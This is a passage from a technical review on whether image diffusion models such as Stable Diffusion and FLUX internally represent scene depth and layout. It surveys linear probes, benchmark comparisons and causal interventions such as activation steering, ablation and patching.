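Researchers can avoid both problems by adding noise to real photographs of places with measured depth and giving the result to the network. The scene then exists independently of the generator. This works better at moderate noise levels, because with heavy noise the network can only make a best guess at the original. It also assumes that the network treats noisy photographs and its own half-finished pictures alike, which is plausible but not certain, since it is trained only on noisy photographs.

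### Which functions may read the input and the picture?

The random noise that a diffusion model starts from contains some information about layout, so a depth model inside the generator does not automatically count as learned. Ban and Wang (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, found patches of this noise that tend to produce objects. When they moved such a patch into different noise, an object appeared at the patch's new location, even with other prompts. They also trained a detector to find these patches before generation begins. Similarly, *Guided Image Synthesis via Initial Image Editing in Diffusion Model* (2023) describes blocks of noise that tend to turn into certain kinds of content, and swaps blocks to place objects where the user wants them. Whether a depth model counts as learned therefore depends on which functions $\mathcal{F}_X$ includes, because a trained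 detector can compute much more than a linear map. The prompt also contains some information about depth, since "close-up" and "mountain view" imply different distances, so a fair comparison has to include the text.

The result also depends on what we count as the input. If we treat a single late denoising step as the whole network, its input is a latent that already has a layout from earlier steps. Chen and colleagues addressed this by fitting a probe to a layer of the autoencoder, which received the same latents, and it predicted depth much less accurately. This supports the learned condition, although that layer is not a linear function of the latent. MiDaS also failed on the half-finished pictures until step 11 of 15, well after the probe on the denoising network could read the layout of a room. But MiDaS is designed for clean pictures, and an estimator trained on noisy ones might have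 succeeded earlier.

Comparing linear maps is also difficult because a probe on a layer has far more weights to adjust than a probe on the latent. The latent has four numbers per cell, while the layers that Chen and colleagues probed have between 320 and 1,280. For such cases, Li and colleagues suggest a control that replaces $f_1$ with a random function producing equally many numbers. The copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights serves as this control, and the trained network clearly beat it. A control can also rule out cues in the picture. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), which looks for viewing direction in vision models, includes one that measurements on the image itself cannot pass.

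Whether a property meets the emergent condition depends almost completely on the choice of functions. The depth labels come from running MiDaS on the finished pictures, so a function that computes depth from a picture certainly exists. If $\mathcal{F}_Y$ includes networks as powerful as MiDaS, depth can never be emergent. If it contains only linear maps, depth probably is emergent, since a pixel's colour reveals little about its distance. Li and colleagues want $\mathcal{F}_Y$ to parallel $\mathcal{F}_Z$, which favours the linear choice. As a rough check, the autoencoder probe recovered the main object's region fairly well from the fully denoised latent, but recovered depth only poorly. This suggests that depth is emergent and that the division into object and background is borderline.

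The emergent and causal conditions are also hard to satisfy together. To test whether depth is causal, a researcher needs a function $q$ that estimates depth from the finished picture. If $M$ and $A$ are both depth maps, the causal condition becomes $q \circ f_2 = g$, which the emergent condition rules out for functions in $\mathcal{F}_Y$. Depth can therefore satisfy both conditions only if $q$ is too complicated to belong to $\mathcal{F}_Y$. Researchers should fix the function classes before running the test, because otherwise they could choose them afterwards to get either answer.

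### Is the definition too weak?

Li and colleagues call their criteria relatively weak. They name a joint model of states, actions and results as an important extension because the criteria leave out actions.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write down a requirement of this kind for systems that control something. Let $s$ be the state of the environment, $a$ an action, $T$ the true rule for the next state, $\hat T$ the learned rule, and $r$ the map from states to internal representations. The model is *faithful* if

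$$\hat T(r(s),\,a) = r(T(s,\,a))$$

and if different states always have different representations. Predicting internally then gives the same result as letting the world change and representing it afterwards. They show why reading the state isn't enough with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They gave the system a perfect copy of the state and added errors only to its predictions. Probes continued to read the state perfectly, while the predictions and the performance on the task got worse. This system would still have a world model of the map type.

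Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider exclude spatial maps and video generators from their analysis as different kinds of model, so their results don't directly count against a still-image generator. But their equation extends naturally to still pictures if $a$ is an edit, such as moving a lamp, and $T$ is the edit's immediate effect on the scene. Changing the internal scene should then give the same representation as starting from the edited scene, with the shadows already in their new places, a requirement close to counterfactual consistency.

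Li and colleagues respond to the criticism that their definition is too weak by saying they were looking for a minimum that is still interesting and that others can build on. As a minimum, the definition is useful for rejecting claims, since a depth map doesn't meet it if only a very complicated probe can find the map or if the map has no effect on the picture. The definition is less useful for judging whether a generator that performs well will also do so on new cases. Under the definition, the generator that uses its three values to look up trained pictures has a causal world model of the trained scenes, even though it fails on all others.

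## Can the layout of a scene be read from inside the network?

Chen and colleagues found that a very simple probe can read the layout of a scene from inside Stable Diffusion 1.4. Later work has extended the method to other scene variables, real photographs and newer generators, with more mixed results.

### Linear probes on Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion generated each picture from a different prompt and different starting noise. MiDaS supplied the depth labels, and a second network, TRACER, marked the pixels of the object that stands out most to a human viewer. Chen and colleagues kept 617 pictures and used 246 to fit the probes and 371 to test them.

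The probes read the U-Net's self-attention layers. Let $A_{l,t}$ be the activations of layer $l$ at denoising step $t$. The depth probe applies the same weights $W$ to every cell and enlarges the resulting small map to the size of the picture:

$$\hat d = \mathrm{Interp}(W A_{l,t})$$

$W$ has at most 1,280 weights. The object probe has twice as many, because it computes one score for "object" and one for "background" and picks the higher. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of 16 layers at each of 15 steps, or 240 probes for each task.

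They scored the object probe with the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the predicted region $P$ overlaps the labelled region $T$:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

If both regions cover 100 cells and share 85 of them, the score is 0.85. The probes also averaged 0.85 at the last step, on layers in the second half of the U-Net. No probe scored above 0.30 on a copy of the network with random weights.

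Depth error was measured as the root mean squared difference between prediction and label across all pixels. It averaged 0.47 for the trained network, against 0.95 for the best probe on the random network, so the squared error was about a quarter as large. These errors are in the relative units MiDaS outputs, not metres. The units are proportional to one divided by the distance, so confusing one metre with two adds far more error than confusing ten with eleven.

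The random network is an easy baseline for the object probe to beat. If the object fills a quarter of the picture, a probe that labels the whole picture "object" scores 0.40. A harder baseline would use the average object mask of the training pictures for every test picture. For depth, it would use a map that is near at the bottom and far at the top. Because the test pictures contain people, vehicles, furniture and animals in many arrangements, the trained network would probably still do better, but by a smaller margin.

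Depth was harder to read from the convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring cells. Their scores improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 by 8 cells, so that one filter covered much of the picture. We would expect this if working out depth takes information from the whole scene and not just local texture. Another group's work from the same time also supports the result. It found depth in a different diffusion model, though with nonlinear probes, which give weaker evidence than linear ones.

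### The layout comes before the picture

The scores rose steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. By step 2 the object probe could outline the main object, although the decoded picture still looked like noise to a person. In the picture of a room, the depth probe showed the layout at step 5, while MiDaS failed until step 11.

The table sets these scores beside those of the autoencoder probe.

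| Network | Dice, step 5 | Depth error, step 5 | Dice, step 15 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights | not reported | not reported | 0.30 at best | 0.95 at best |

The gap at step 5 is large, but it may not be due only to what the two networks compute. The denoising network also receives the prompt and was trained on noisy latents. The autoencoder learned to decode clean ones, so it may fail at step 5 simply because the input is unfamiliar. Step 15 allows a fairer comparison, since the latent is clean by then and the autoencoder can turn it into a good picture. The autoencoder's depth error is still 0.84, not much better than the random network's. So the denoising network computes something about depth that a probe can't easily get from the latent,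 though the evidence for this is weaker for the object's outline.

If the sampler adds no randomness, the latent and the prompt determine the picture, so in one sense the input already contains the layout. The network converts this information into a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum.

A probe finds only the variable the researcher chose to look for. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) avoided this limitation in *Revelio* by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation using a few active units from a large set. They ran photographs of cats and dogs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and looked at which photographs activated each unit most. In the deepest layer of the U-Net, some units responded to animals in similar positions in the frame, and one to dogs in profile. Units in later layers responded to particular breeds or to textures such as grass. With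 a dataset of more varied objects, units in the deepest layer instead responded to classes such as elephants and sailing ships. So this layer carries information about position in the frame, along with other information such as object class.

### Seven questions about real photographs

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked such readings against real scenes, using photographs that already had annotations, including sensor depth measurements. They asked yes-or-no questions about two regions of a photograph, such as whether one is the shadow of the other.

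Zhan and colleagues add noise to the photograph and run it through Stable Diffusion with an empty prompt. They then average the activations over each region, which gives two lists of numbers, $v_A$ and $v_B$. A linear classifier predicts the answer to the question from the difference $v_A - v_B$. If the order of the regions doesn't matter, as when the question is whether they are made of the same material, the classifier uses the absolute difference $|v_A - v_B|$. They choose the best layer, noise level and classifier setting on one set of photographs and measure performance on another.

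The score is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. The table also includes DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3), OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), and VQGAN (an older autoregressive generator).

| Question about regions A and B | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
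| Is A further away on average? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Is one the other's shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Are they parts of one object that something else divides? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |

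Zhan and colleagues count material and occlusion as the weak points. In one failure, the classifier didn't recognise that two visible parts of a sofa belonged to the same sofa. They leave open whether the network represents these properties badly or stores them in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The classifier scored only slightly higher on perpendicular planes, although Zhan and colleagues list scene geometry among the successes.

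Occlusion matters most for the world-model question because it concerns the parts of a scene that the picture doesn't show. A generator that stores only visible surfaces would have trouble with those parts, like the faulty generator that left a hole in the blue square when it moved the red one.

The near-perfect depth score means less than it seems to, because the task is only to tell which of two regions is further away, and in a photograph of a room, a region's height in the frame often gives the answer. The networks' scores differ much more on the perpendicular-plane task, where Stable Diffusion scores highest.

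The best noise levels lay between 20 and 360 on a scale of 1,000, and the best for depth was 60, which leaves the photograph almost intact. These results therefore show what Stable Diffusion represents when it receives a nearly complete picture. They provide little evidence about whether it lays out a scene in advance, which the early-step results of Chen and colleagues address.

### The same surface from another angle

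A network that represents an object's shape independently of the camera should have similar activations for a chair leg seen from the front and from the side. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks have this property and whether their activations encode depth and surface orientation. They kept the networks' weights fixed, because a generator that estimates depth well after further training may have learned to do so during that training.

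For depth, the researchers used a nonlinear probe that reads several layers at once because, they argued, a network need not store three-dimensional properties linearly. On photographs of rooms, the probe on Stable Diffusion 2.1 came within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 82.6% of pixels, compared with 93.4% for DINOv2 and 52.1% for CLIP. A larger CLIP-type model had scored 99.2 on the two-region question, which suggests that putting two regions in order is much easier than producing a whole depth map.

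The viewpoint test compares activations directly, without a probe. For each point on an object in one photograph, the program finds the point in a second photograph with the most similar activations. It keeps the 1,000 most distinctive matches and checks how many are close to the correct place on the object. The table gives the percentage of these matches that are correct, for the layer of each network with the best average.

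| Change of viewpoint | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DINOv2 | MiDaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 91.2 | 90.6 | 82.2 |
| 30–60° | 58.9 | 69.3 | 56.3 |
| 60–90° | 25.7 | 45.9 | 33.1 |
| 90–120° | 11.1 | 32.0 | 22.9 |

In photographs of rooms, Stable Diffusion had the best score of all the networks when the angle changed by less than 15° (66.4%), but the worst when it changed by more than 60° (8.4%). When El Banani and colleagues compared pictures of chairs, it matched legs with legs and seat corners with seat corners, but often chose the wrong leg or corner. The activations seem to combine the kind of part with its place in the picture, such as "chair leg, on the right". The researchers suspect a connection with a known fault of 3D models made with image generators, which sometimes have a face on more than one side of the head.

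This is consistent with the depth results. Distance from the camera changes when the camera moves, so activations that store it ought to differ between views. But that can't be the whole explanation, because MiDaS also estimates distance from the camera and finds twice as many correct matches at the widest angles. We can conclude at most that Stable Diffusion represents the visible surfaces from one viewpoint. The test provides no evidence of a stored shape that stays the same as the viewer moves around the object.

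### Do all good image features carry depth?

Comparisons with other networks weaken the case for treating readable depth as evidence of a world model. Depth is easier to read from DINOv2, which can't generate images, than from Stable Diffusion. Even DeiT III, trained only to name what is in a picture, reached 86.9% on the room photographs, ahead of Stable Diffusion's 82.6%. El Banani and colleagues consider whether these networks are simply good "image models" whose features are enough for estimating visible surfaces. This wouldn't make the depth readings false, since information about what is in front of what may help a network recognise objects as well as draw them. But it does mean we can learn little about how a generator draws from the depth readable when it processes a photograph. This objection applies less to the early-step results, because the scene isn't yet visible at those steps.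 Chen and colleagues also altered the activations to test whether the generator uses them.

### Diffusion transformers

There is less evidence for diffusion transformers, the design of most current systems. The closest result is from *MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026), which reads depth, object outlines and object classes from FLUX.1-dev, a generator with 12 billion weights, without changing any of them. The researchers add noise to a photograph at four levels, collect activations from four layers at each level, and train a decoder to combine them. On room photographs, 95.1% of the predicted distances were within a factor of 1.25 of the true ones, compared with 94.5% for a version of DINOv3 that the researchers trained further for the task.

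With activations from only the cleanest level, the figure for FLUX fell to 82.0%. Akarken and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over the denoising process. Their comparison shows that the cleanest level alone is less informative than all four levels together, but a single intermediate level might have done nearly as well as all four.

The result also doesn't show that depth is simple to read. The decoders have about 36 million adjustable numbers in total, thousands of times as many as the linear depth probes on Stable Diffusion, so they can do much of the depth estimation themselves. They also receive maps of how strongly each part of the picture relates to the words "near" and "far". The paper's ablations, which remove one component at a time, don't include a FLUX with random weights, so we don't know how much depth information such a decoder could recover from an untrained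 network.

*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) presents pictures of Stable Diffusion 3.5's activations rather than scores. It reduces the numbers in each cell to the few combinations that vary most and displays them as colours. In both the Medium and Large versions, the shape and position of the main objects, such as a bicycle and its parts, settle within about the first 30% of the generation process. This resembles the early layout in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the colours don't show whether the activations contain distances or only outlines. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) goes further for video by training probes for depth and camera position on frozen models.

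### Which generators meet the criterion?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 meets the decodability criterion for relative depth and for the position of the main object. Linear probes recover both in pictures they weren't fitted on, and do much better than they do on the random network. In the photograph tests, it also meets the criterion for flat surfaces, support and shadows. Material and occlusion are only partly readable, and its features don't identify the same point on an object across large changes of viewpoint.

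FLUX.1-dev probably meets the criterion for depth, but a decoder with millions of weights can't establish that. A linear probe on single layers, with a random-weight copy of the model as a control, could settle this, and anyone with enough computing power could run it because the weights are public. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, there is evidence of an early layout but not yet of readable depth. The question is open for GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 because their weights aren't public.

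## Does the generator use the scene information that can be read from it?

A probe may be able to read depth that plays no part in the drawing, as with the stored values in the idle-scene generator. Scene information is almost certain to be present in a layer because, as Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *GAN Dissection*, a layer that passes on all the data needed to draw a picture must contain the information about which objects the picture will show. A linear probe finds only information that is easy to reach, but the later layers may still get the same fact from somewhere else. In the street picture, they might rely on the height of each cell in the frame and on the outlines of the car and the bakery. The probe's weighted sum would then be right only because distance correlates with those cues, and changing the sum would not change the picture.

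### Moving the object inside Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues tested whether the generator uses this information on the 371 test pictures from their probe study. They shifted the mask of each picture's main object by 90 to 120 pixels along each axis, in random directions, on a 512-by-512 canvas. Five shifts per picture gave 1,855 trials. They then generated each picture again from the same prompt and starting noise, but interrupted the network at chosen layers.

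At each interruption, they kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations instead. If $A$ stands for the activations, $p$ for the probe and $m'$ for the shifted mask, the adjustment follows the gradient

$$g = \frac{\partial\, L\big(p(A),\, m'\big)}{\partial A}$$

where $L$ is the probe's error. For each number in $A$, the gradient gives the rate at which the error would change if that number rose. Moving all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeating this, leads to activations from which the probe reads the object in its new place. The network then continues from there. The later denoising steps run normally, but they start from a latent that the altered steps produced, so the change carries forward.

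For depth, Chen and colleagues shifted the whole depth map in the same way and filled the empty strip with values from the map's edge.

| | Object mask | Depth map |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention layers altered | the 9 in the second half of the U-Net | all 16 |
| Denoising steps altered, of 15 | first 5 | first 3 |
| Measure | Dice (higher is better) | depth error (lower is better) |
| New target compared with the original picture | 0.46 | 1.02 |
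| New target compared with the altered picture | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The scores are medians over 1,851 pictures for the object and 1,855 for depth. In a preliminary study, altering more steps than these had almost no further effect. Changes made only in late steps couldn't effectively move the object, which fits the probing result that the layout settles early.

The object's baseline of 0.46 is high because the objects are large. Ignoring the edges of the frame, a square would have to be about 325 pixels wide to overlap this much with a copy of itself shifted by 105 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The score of 0.69 is more fairly compared with the probes' scores in ordinary runs than with a perfect match. At step 5, those were 0.84 for the object and 0.53 for depth, so the depth intervention did rather well. Chen and colleagues also used a series of shifted masks to make a motorbike move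 through the picture from one image to the next, with the prompt and noise unchanged.

### Placing an object further away

A shifted depth map contains mostly the same distances in new places, so the large experiment tests position more than distance. To change distance, Chen and colleagues copied the main object's part of the depth map to a second place, so that the map contained two objects at the same depth. They then increased the copy's depth in stages.

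A second object appeared in the requested place, and it looked more distant as its depth value increased. Some examples also showed blur, and in another the object became smaller. Chen and colleagues had to edit these depth maps by hand, so they report examples but no scores.

The change in size is hard to interpret. They shrank the copy in the depth map as they moved it back, to respect perspective, so a network that used only the outline would also have drawn a smaller object. The blur is better evidence because a smaller outline doesn't require blur. But many photographs have a sharp subject and a blurred background, so the network may have responded to the category "background" rather than to distance. Steering can also target blur directly. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) sets out to steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards shallow depth of field (a narrow zone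 of sharp focus), using 1,200 pictures labelled as shallow or deep.

A cleaner experiment would keep the outline fixed and change only the distance. If the car and a lamp post overlap, for instance, swapping their distances should change which one hides the other.

### What else could have moved the object?

The depth probe applies the same list of weights, $w$, at every cell. Leaving aside the enlargement of the map to the size of the picture, the gradient for the activations $a_i$ at cell $i$ is

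$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat d_i}\, w$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the depth that the probe reads there. The gradient thus points along $w$ at every cell, and only its size and sign vary. Following it paints a pattern in the shape of the new map onto the layer. Later layers may use this pattern as a depth map. But they may also treat it as a rough sketch. At the early steps the latent is still mostly noise, and a disturbance in the shape of an object may be enough for the following steps to develop the object there.

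The two explanations are hard to tell apart for the object mask, and the difference matters less there because a sketch of where the object will go is already a simple layout variable. The difference matters a great deal for depth, because a sketch need not contain any distances. The main object is also usually nearer than its surroundings, so a direction that tracks nearness will partly track the object. Ban and Wang made objects appear in new places just by moving patches of the starting noise, which gives the sketch explanation some independent support.

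To test this explanation directly, a researcher could replace $w$ with a random list of numbers, paint it in the same shape and at the same strength, and measure how far the object moves. Chen and colleagues report comparing their interventions only with no intervention, not with interventions along random directions or ones matched in size. Their optimiser, Adam, also rescales the change to each number separately. The actual changes therefore don't run exactly along $w$, and we can't attribute the whole effect to the direction that the probe reads.

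The result still has some value without the missing control. An unstructured random change is unlikely to explain it, because the shifts went in random directions and a change unrelated to the target would not make the object follow them. A random pattern in the shape of the target is a much more serious alternative, and the published scores can't rule it out.

The altered activations may also be unlike anything the network produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this often happens across a wide range of intervention methods. The mismatch can be harmless, but it can also produce effects that mislead researchers about how the network normally works. Chen and colleagues used a loss that rewards only the new probe reading and has no term to keep activations near their usual values. The altered pictures still show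 recognisable objects, which is reassuring, but the later layers could have produced them in an unusual way.

A causal test has to move activations somewhat away from normal, as Li and colleagues' advice on testing implies. A reasonable compromise is to make the smallest change that works and take the new values from real runs of the network.

### Ablation and patching

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) used random directions as a control and took replacement values from real pictures. The network was a vision transformer trained only to name what a photograph shows, so the results aren't evidence about image generators, but the procedure could be applied to one.

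The transformer has 12 layers and represents a photograph as 196 patches with 768 numbers each. At layer 8, a linear probe estimated the distance of each patch in photographs of rooms with an average error of 0.875 metres, compared with about 1.1 metres for a copy with random weights. Sanghavi then removed the direction that the probe reads, a procedure called ablation:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

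Here $h$ is the list of activations for one patch, and $\hat w$ is the probe's weight list scaled to length one. The subtraction removes the part of $h$ that lies along $\hat w$ and leaves the rest unchanged. After this removal, the probe's error at layer 8 rose to 1.60 metres. When Sanghavi removed each of ten random directions instead, the error stayed at 0.874 metres on average. Sanghavi describes the effect of random directions as below 1%, although the figures for the input layer show a rise of about 9%.

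The contrast follows largely from the algebra. After the subtraction, the probe's weighted sum is zero for every patch, so the probe gives the same distance everywhere. A random direction among 768 dimensions is almost at right angles to $\hat w$, so removing it hardly affects the sum. Sanghavi concedes that the experiment shows that the direction matters to the probe, not that the network uses depth to classify pictures. Showing that would require measuring the effect on the network's own output.

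While the generator is making a picture, a researcher could remove the direction from which the probe reads depth, then measure the finished picture's depth with MiDaS, which doesn't rely on the probe. If the picture lost its consistent depth but kept its objects and colours, and removing random directions did not have the same effect, that would be strong evidence that the generator uses the direction.

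Sanghavi's other intervention, activation patching, swaps the depth component between two photographs:

$$h'_{\text{1}} = h_{\text{1}} - (h_{\text{1}}\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w + (h_{\text{2}}\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

The activations for photograph 1 now carry the depth component from photograph 2, and the other 767 dimensions stay the same. Every value comes from a real photograph, but the network may never produce this combination itself. Sanghavi made this swap for 20 pairs of photographs with strongly contrasting depth and then read depth from the later layers. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later, 40% two layers later and 18% at the last layer. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained at the next layer.

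Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer from its other activations. If Stable Diffusion does the same, a change at a single layer would soon fade. This could explain why Chen and colleagues' depth intervention worked better when they altered all the self-attention layers.

### Switching objects off and on

Bau and colleagues' interventions are older but in some respects better controlled. The researchers studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which generate a picture in a single pass. A GAN is trained against a second network, which is itself trained to distinguish the GAN's pictures from real photographs. The GANs in this study took no prompt, and each generated only one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms.

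A layer of such a network consists of several hundred units, each of which is a small map with one number per location. Bau and colleagues first looked for units whose maps matched the places where a given kind of object appeared. One unit in a dining-room GAN matched tables of many colours, materials and shapes, seen from different viewpoints. Because a match is only a correlation, they then forced sets of units to zero, or to a fixed high value, and measured the difference:

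$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

Here $x_{\text{on}}$ and $x_{\text{off}}$ are the pictures with the units forced on and off, and $s_c$ marks where a separate segmentation network finds objects of class $c$. For each class, an optimisation selected the 20 out of 512 units with the largest effect on that class.

In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that the GAN has learned which objects are optional, since chairs are close to essential in a conference room. Alternatively, more than 20 units may carry information about chairs, so that the remaining units make up for those switched off.

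Bau and colleagues ran a random control only for units that cause visual faults. Switching off 20 of these units improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, which rules out that any small disturbance of the layer would have improved the pictures. For removing objects, they compared two ways of choosing the relevant units instead of using a random control. The effects were still fairly specific, since removing the trees from a church scene left the building in place.

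To insert a door into a church scene, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units at a single location to the average value they have where the GAN draws doors. A door often appeared if the location was on a building, and its size, orientation and material suited the wall. The same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree. When they traced the change through the network, they found that later layers amplified it, with a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky.

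The later layers therefore combine the output of the door units with information about the surroundings, rather than just pasting in a stored picture of a door. They could do this without representing a three-dimensional scene, because a network could learn from flat photographs that doors border on bricks and never on clouds. The experiments show that the generator causally uses information about which objects are present, but they don't show whether it uses information about distance.

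### How a small transformer places two objects

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) traced a layout from the prompt's words to the picture. They trained small diffusion transformers on pictures of two coloured shapes on a grey background, with prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The training data covered three shapes, two colours and eight spatial relations.

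In one version, the text encoder gave each word a fixed random list of numbers and a code for its place in the sentence. The transformer therefore had to learn what "above" means from the pictures. Wang and colleagues found that two attention heads do most of the work. (An attention layer contains several heads, which make their comparisons in parallel.)

The relation head compares the relation word with the position of each cell in the grid. For "above", the result is highest at the top of the picture and falls smoothly toward the bottom. The head is active from the first denoising step, when the picture is still pure noise, and writes a tag into the cells where the first object should go. The object head, two layers further on, becomes active a few steps later. Cells with the right tag take in information from the word for that object's shape, and the shape develops there.

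Wang and colleagues tested both heads by ablation. When they removed the relation head's response to the relation word, the share of pictures with the correct relation fell from 67% to 33%. When they removed the object head's response to the shape word, the share with correct shapes fell from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads is a better control than leaving the network untouched, and it made little difference. They also showed that the object head reads the tag, by feeding the relation head's output, along with the position codes, directly into it. The tagged cells then responded selectively to the word "square", and hardly did so without the tag.

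A second version used T5, a pretrained language model that mixes information from the whole sentence into the numbers for each word. This transformer drew the relations just as accurately, but it took the relation from the word for the second shape, so hiding the relation word had little effect. Wang and colleagues estimated which part of the second shape word's numbers stood for "lower left", subtracted it and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

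Adding "the" before the second object in the prompt reduced the T5 version's accuracy on relations from 81% to 50%, while the version with random word codes stayed at about 85%. Two generators can therefore draw the same pictures but use their layout information in different ways, one much more fragile than the other.

These circuits arrange flat shapes in two dimensions, and the networks were trained only on images of such shapes. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained general-purpose generator, and found a small number of attention heads strongly associated with spatial relations. But PixArt-Sigma is weak at producing these relations, and its accuracy was more than trivial for only 8 of 30 object pairs.

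### Interventions on larger generators

More evidence about layout comes from Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, who also worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but didn't use a depth or object probe. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from 200,000 prompts, which gave them thousands of directions, $f_c$, many of them linked to a recognisable kind of object. To put all the apples in the lower right quarter of a picture, they changed the update $\Delta$ that a layer makes at each cell:

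$$\tilde\Delta = \begin{cases}\Delta + \beta \sum_c f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter}\\[2pt] \Delta - \sum_c f_c & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

The sum covers the directions linked to apples, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the intervention. Early in generation, the intervention controlled the composition effectively. By the middle stage, the composition was fixed but the intervention could still change the style, and near the end it changed only fine texture.

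Two research groups have moved objects in the same generator with different methods, and both found that only early changes work. This makes the result less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one probe. But Tinaz and colleagues' method also imposes a pattern on a chosen region, so a random pattern in the same region would be a useful control for it too.

Interventions on FLUX.1, a larger diffusion transformer, have been more delicate. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) reports that adding a direction from a sparse autoencoder often has the expected effect, but only if the prompt is already related to the direction's concept. A direction for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Adding directions at the first five of seven steps worked, but adding them at all seven caused visible faults, possibly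 because activations left their normal range.

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that when FLUX.1's activations were moved steadily along a fixed straight direction, the target attribute stayed the same at first and then switched abruptly. A learned curved path produced intermediate stages. The experiments tested attributes of the picture, not depth, but if depth behaves similarly, moving activations along a linear probe's direction could fail to shift a car back by small amounts even in a generator that uses distance.

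Patching and ablation are becoming easier to run on such models. *DreamReader* (2026) describes causal analysis of text-to-image models as fragmented and largely limited to isolated probing. It provides a common set of tools for patching and ablation across diffusion designs.

### The verdict on causal use

Stable Diffusion 1.4 meets the criterion for layout. Changing its internal record of where an object will go moves the object in the picture, and the sparse-autoencoder results make it unlikely that this effect is an artifact of the probe. The GANs meet the criterion for the presence of several kinds of object, and the small transformers meet it for the arrangement of two shapes.

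Stable Diffusion 1.4 probably uses depth information to generate images, but this has not been established. The drop in error from 1.02 to 0.63 is large, but it could have come from moving the layout, without the network using any distances. The experiment that changed distance directly consists of a few hand-made examples. If a random pattern in the shape of the new depth map worked as well as the probe's direction, there would be little evidence left that the network uses depth. The evidence would be strong if the random pattern failed and patching the depth component alone changed which of two objects hides the other.

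The interventions described here show that internal directions in FLUX.1 and the other large open generators can affect a picture's content and style. They don't show whether those generators use an internal depth map.

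## Does the generator store a scene as a few separate factors?

A colour picture of a street at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, but the street itself can vary in far fewer ways. The car has a position, a heading and a colour, the sun has a height and a compass direction, and the camera has a position and an angle. If a generator computes the scene before drawing it, we might expect it to contain a short description with a separate entry for each of these variables. The criterion of compact factors requires the description to be both short and separable, and a description can be one without being the other.

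*Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026) states the ideal formally. Each picture $x$ comes from a list of independent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$, such as an object's shape, position and colour:

$$x \sim p_\theta(x \mid z), \qquad p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} p(z_i)$$

With such a list, we can mix two scenes, A and B:

$$\tilde z = S \odot z^{(A)} + (1 - S) \odot z^{(B)}$$

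Here $S$ is a list of ones and zeros that selects which factors come from A, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If A shows a red car at sunset and B shows a blue car at noon, taking only the lighting from B should give a red car at noon.

Storing factors separately can also reduce the amount of training data a generator needs. In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain that a network storing $K$ variables with $N$ values each needs roughly $N^K$ examples if it stores them jointly, but may need only about $KN$ if it stores them separately. For three variables with ten values each, that is roughly 1,000 examples compared with 30.

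### Measuring side effects

Researchers usually look for factors in the form of latent directions. A latent direction is a list of numbers $n$ that changes one property of the picture when we add it to the generator's internal code $z$:

$$z' = z + \alpha n$$

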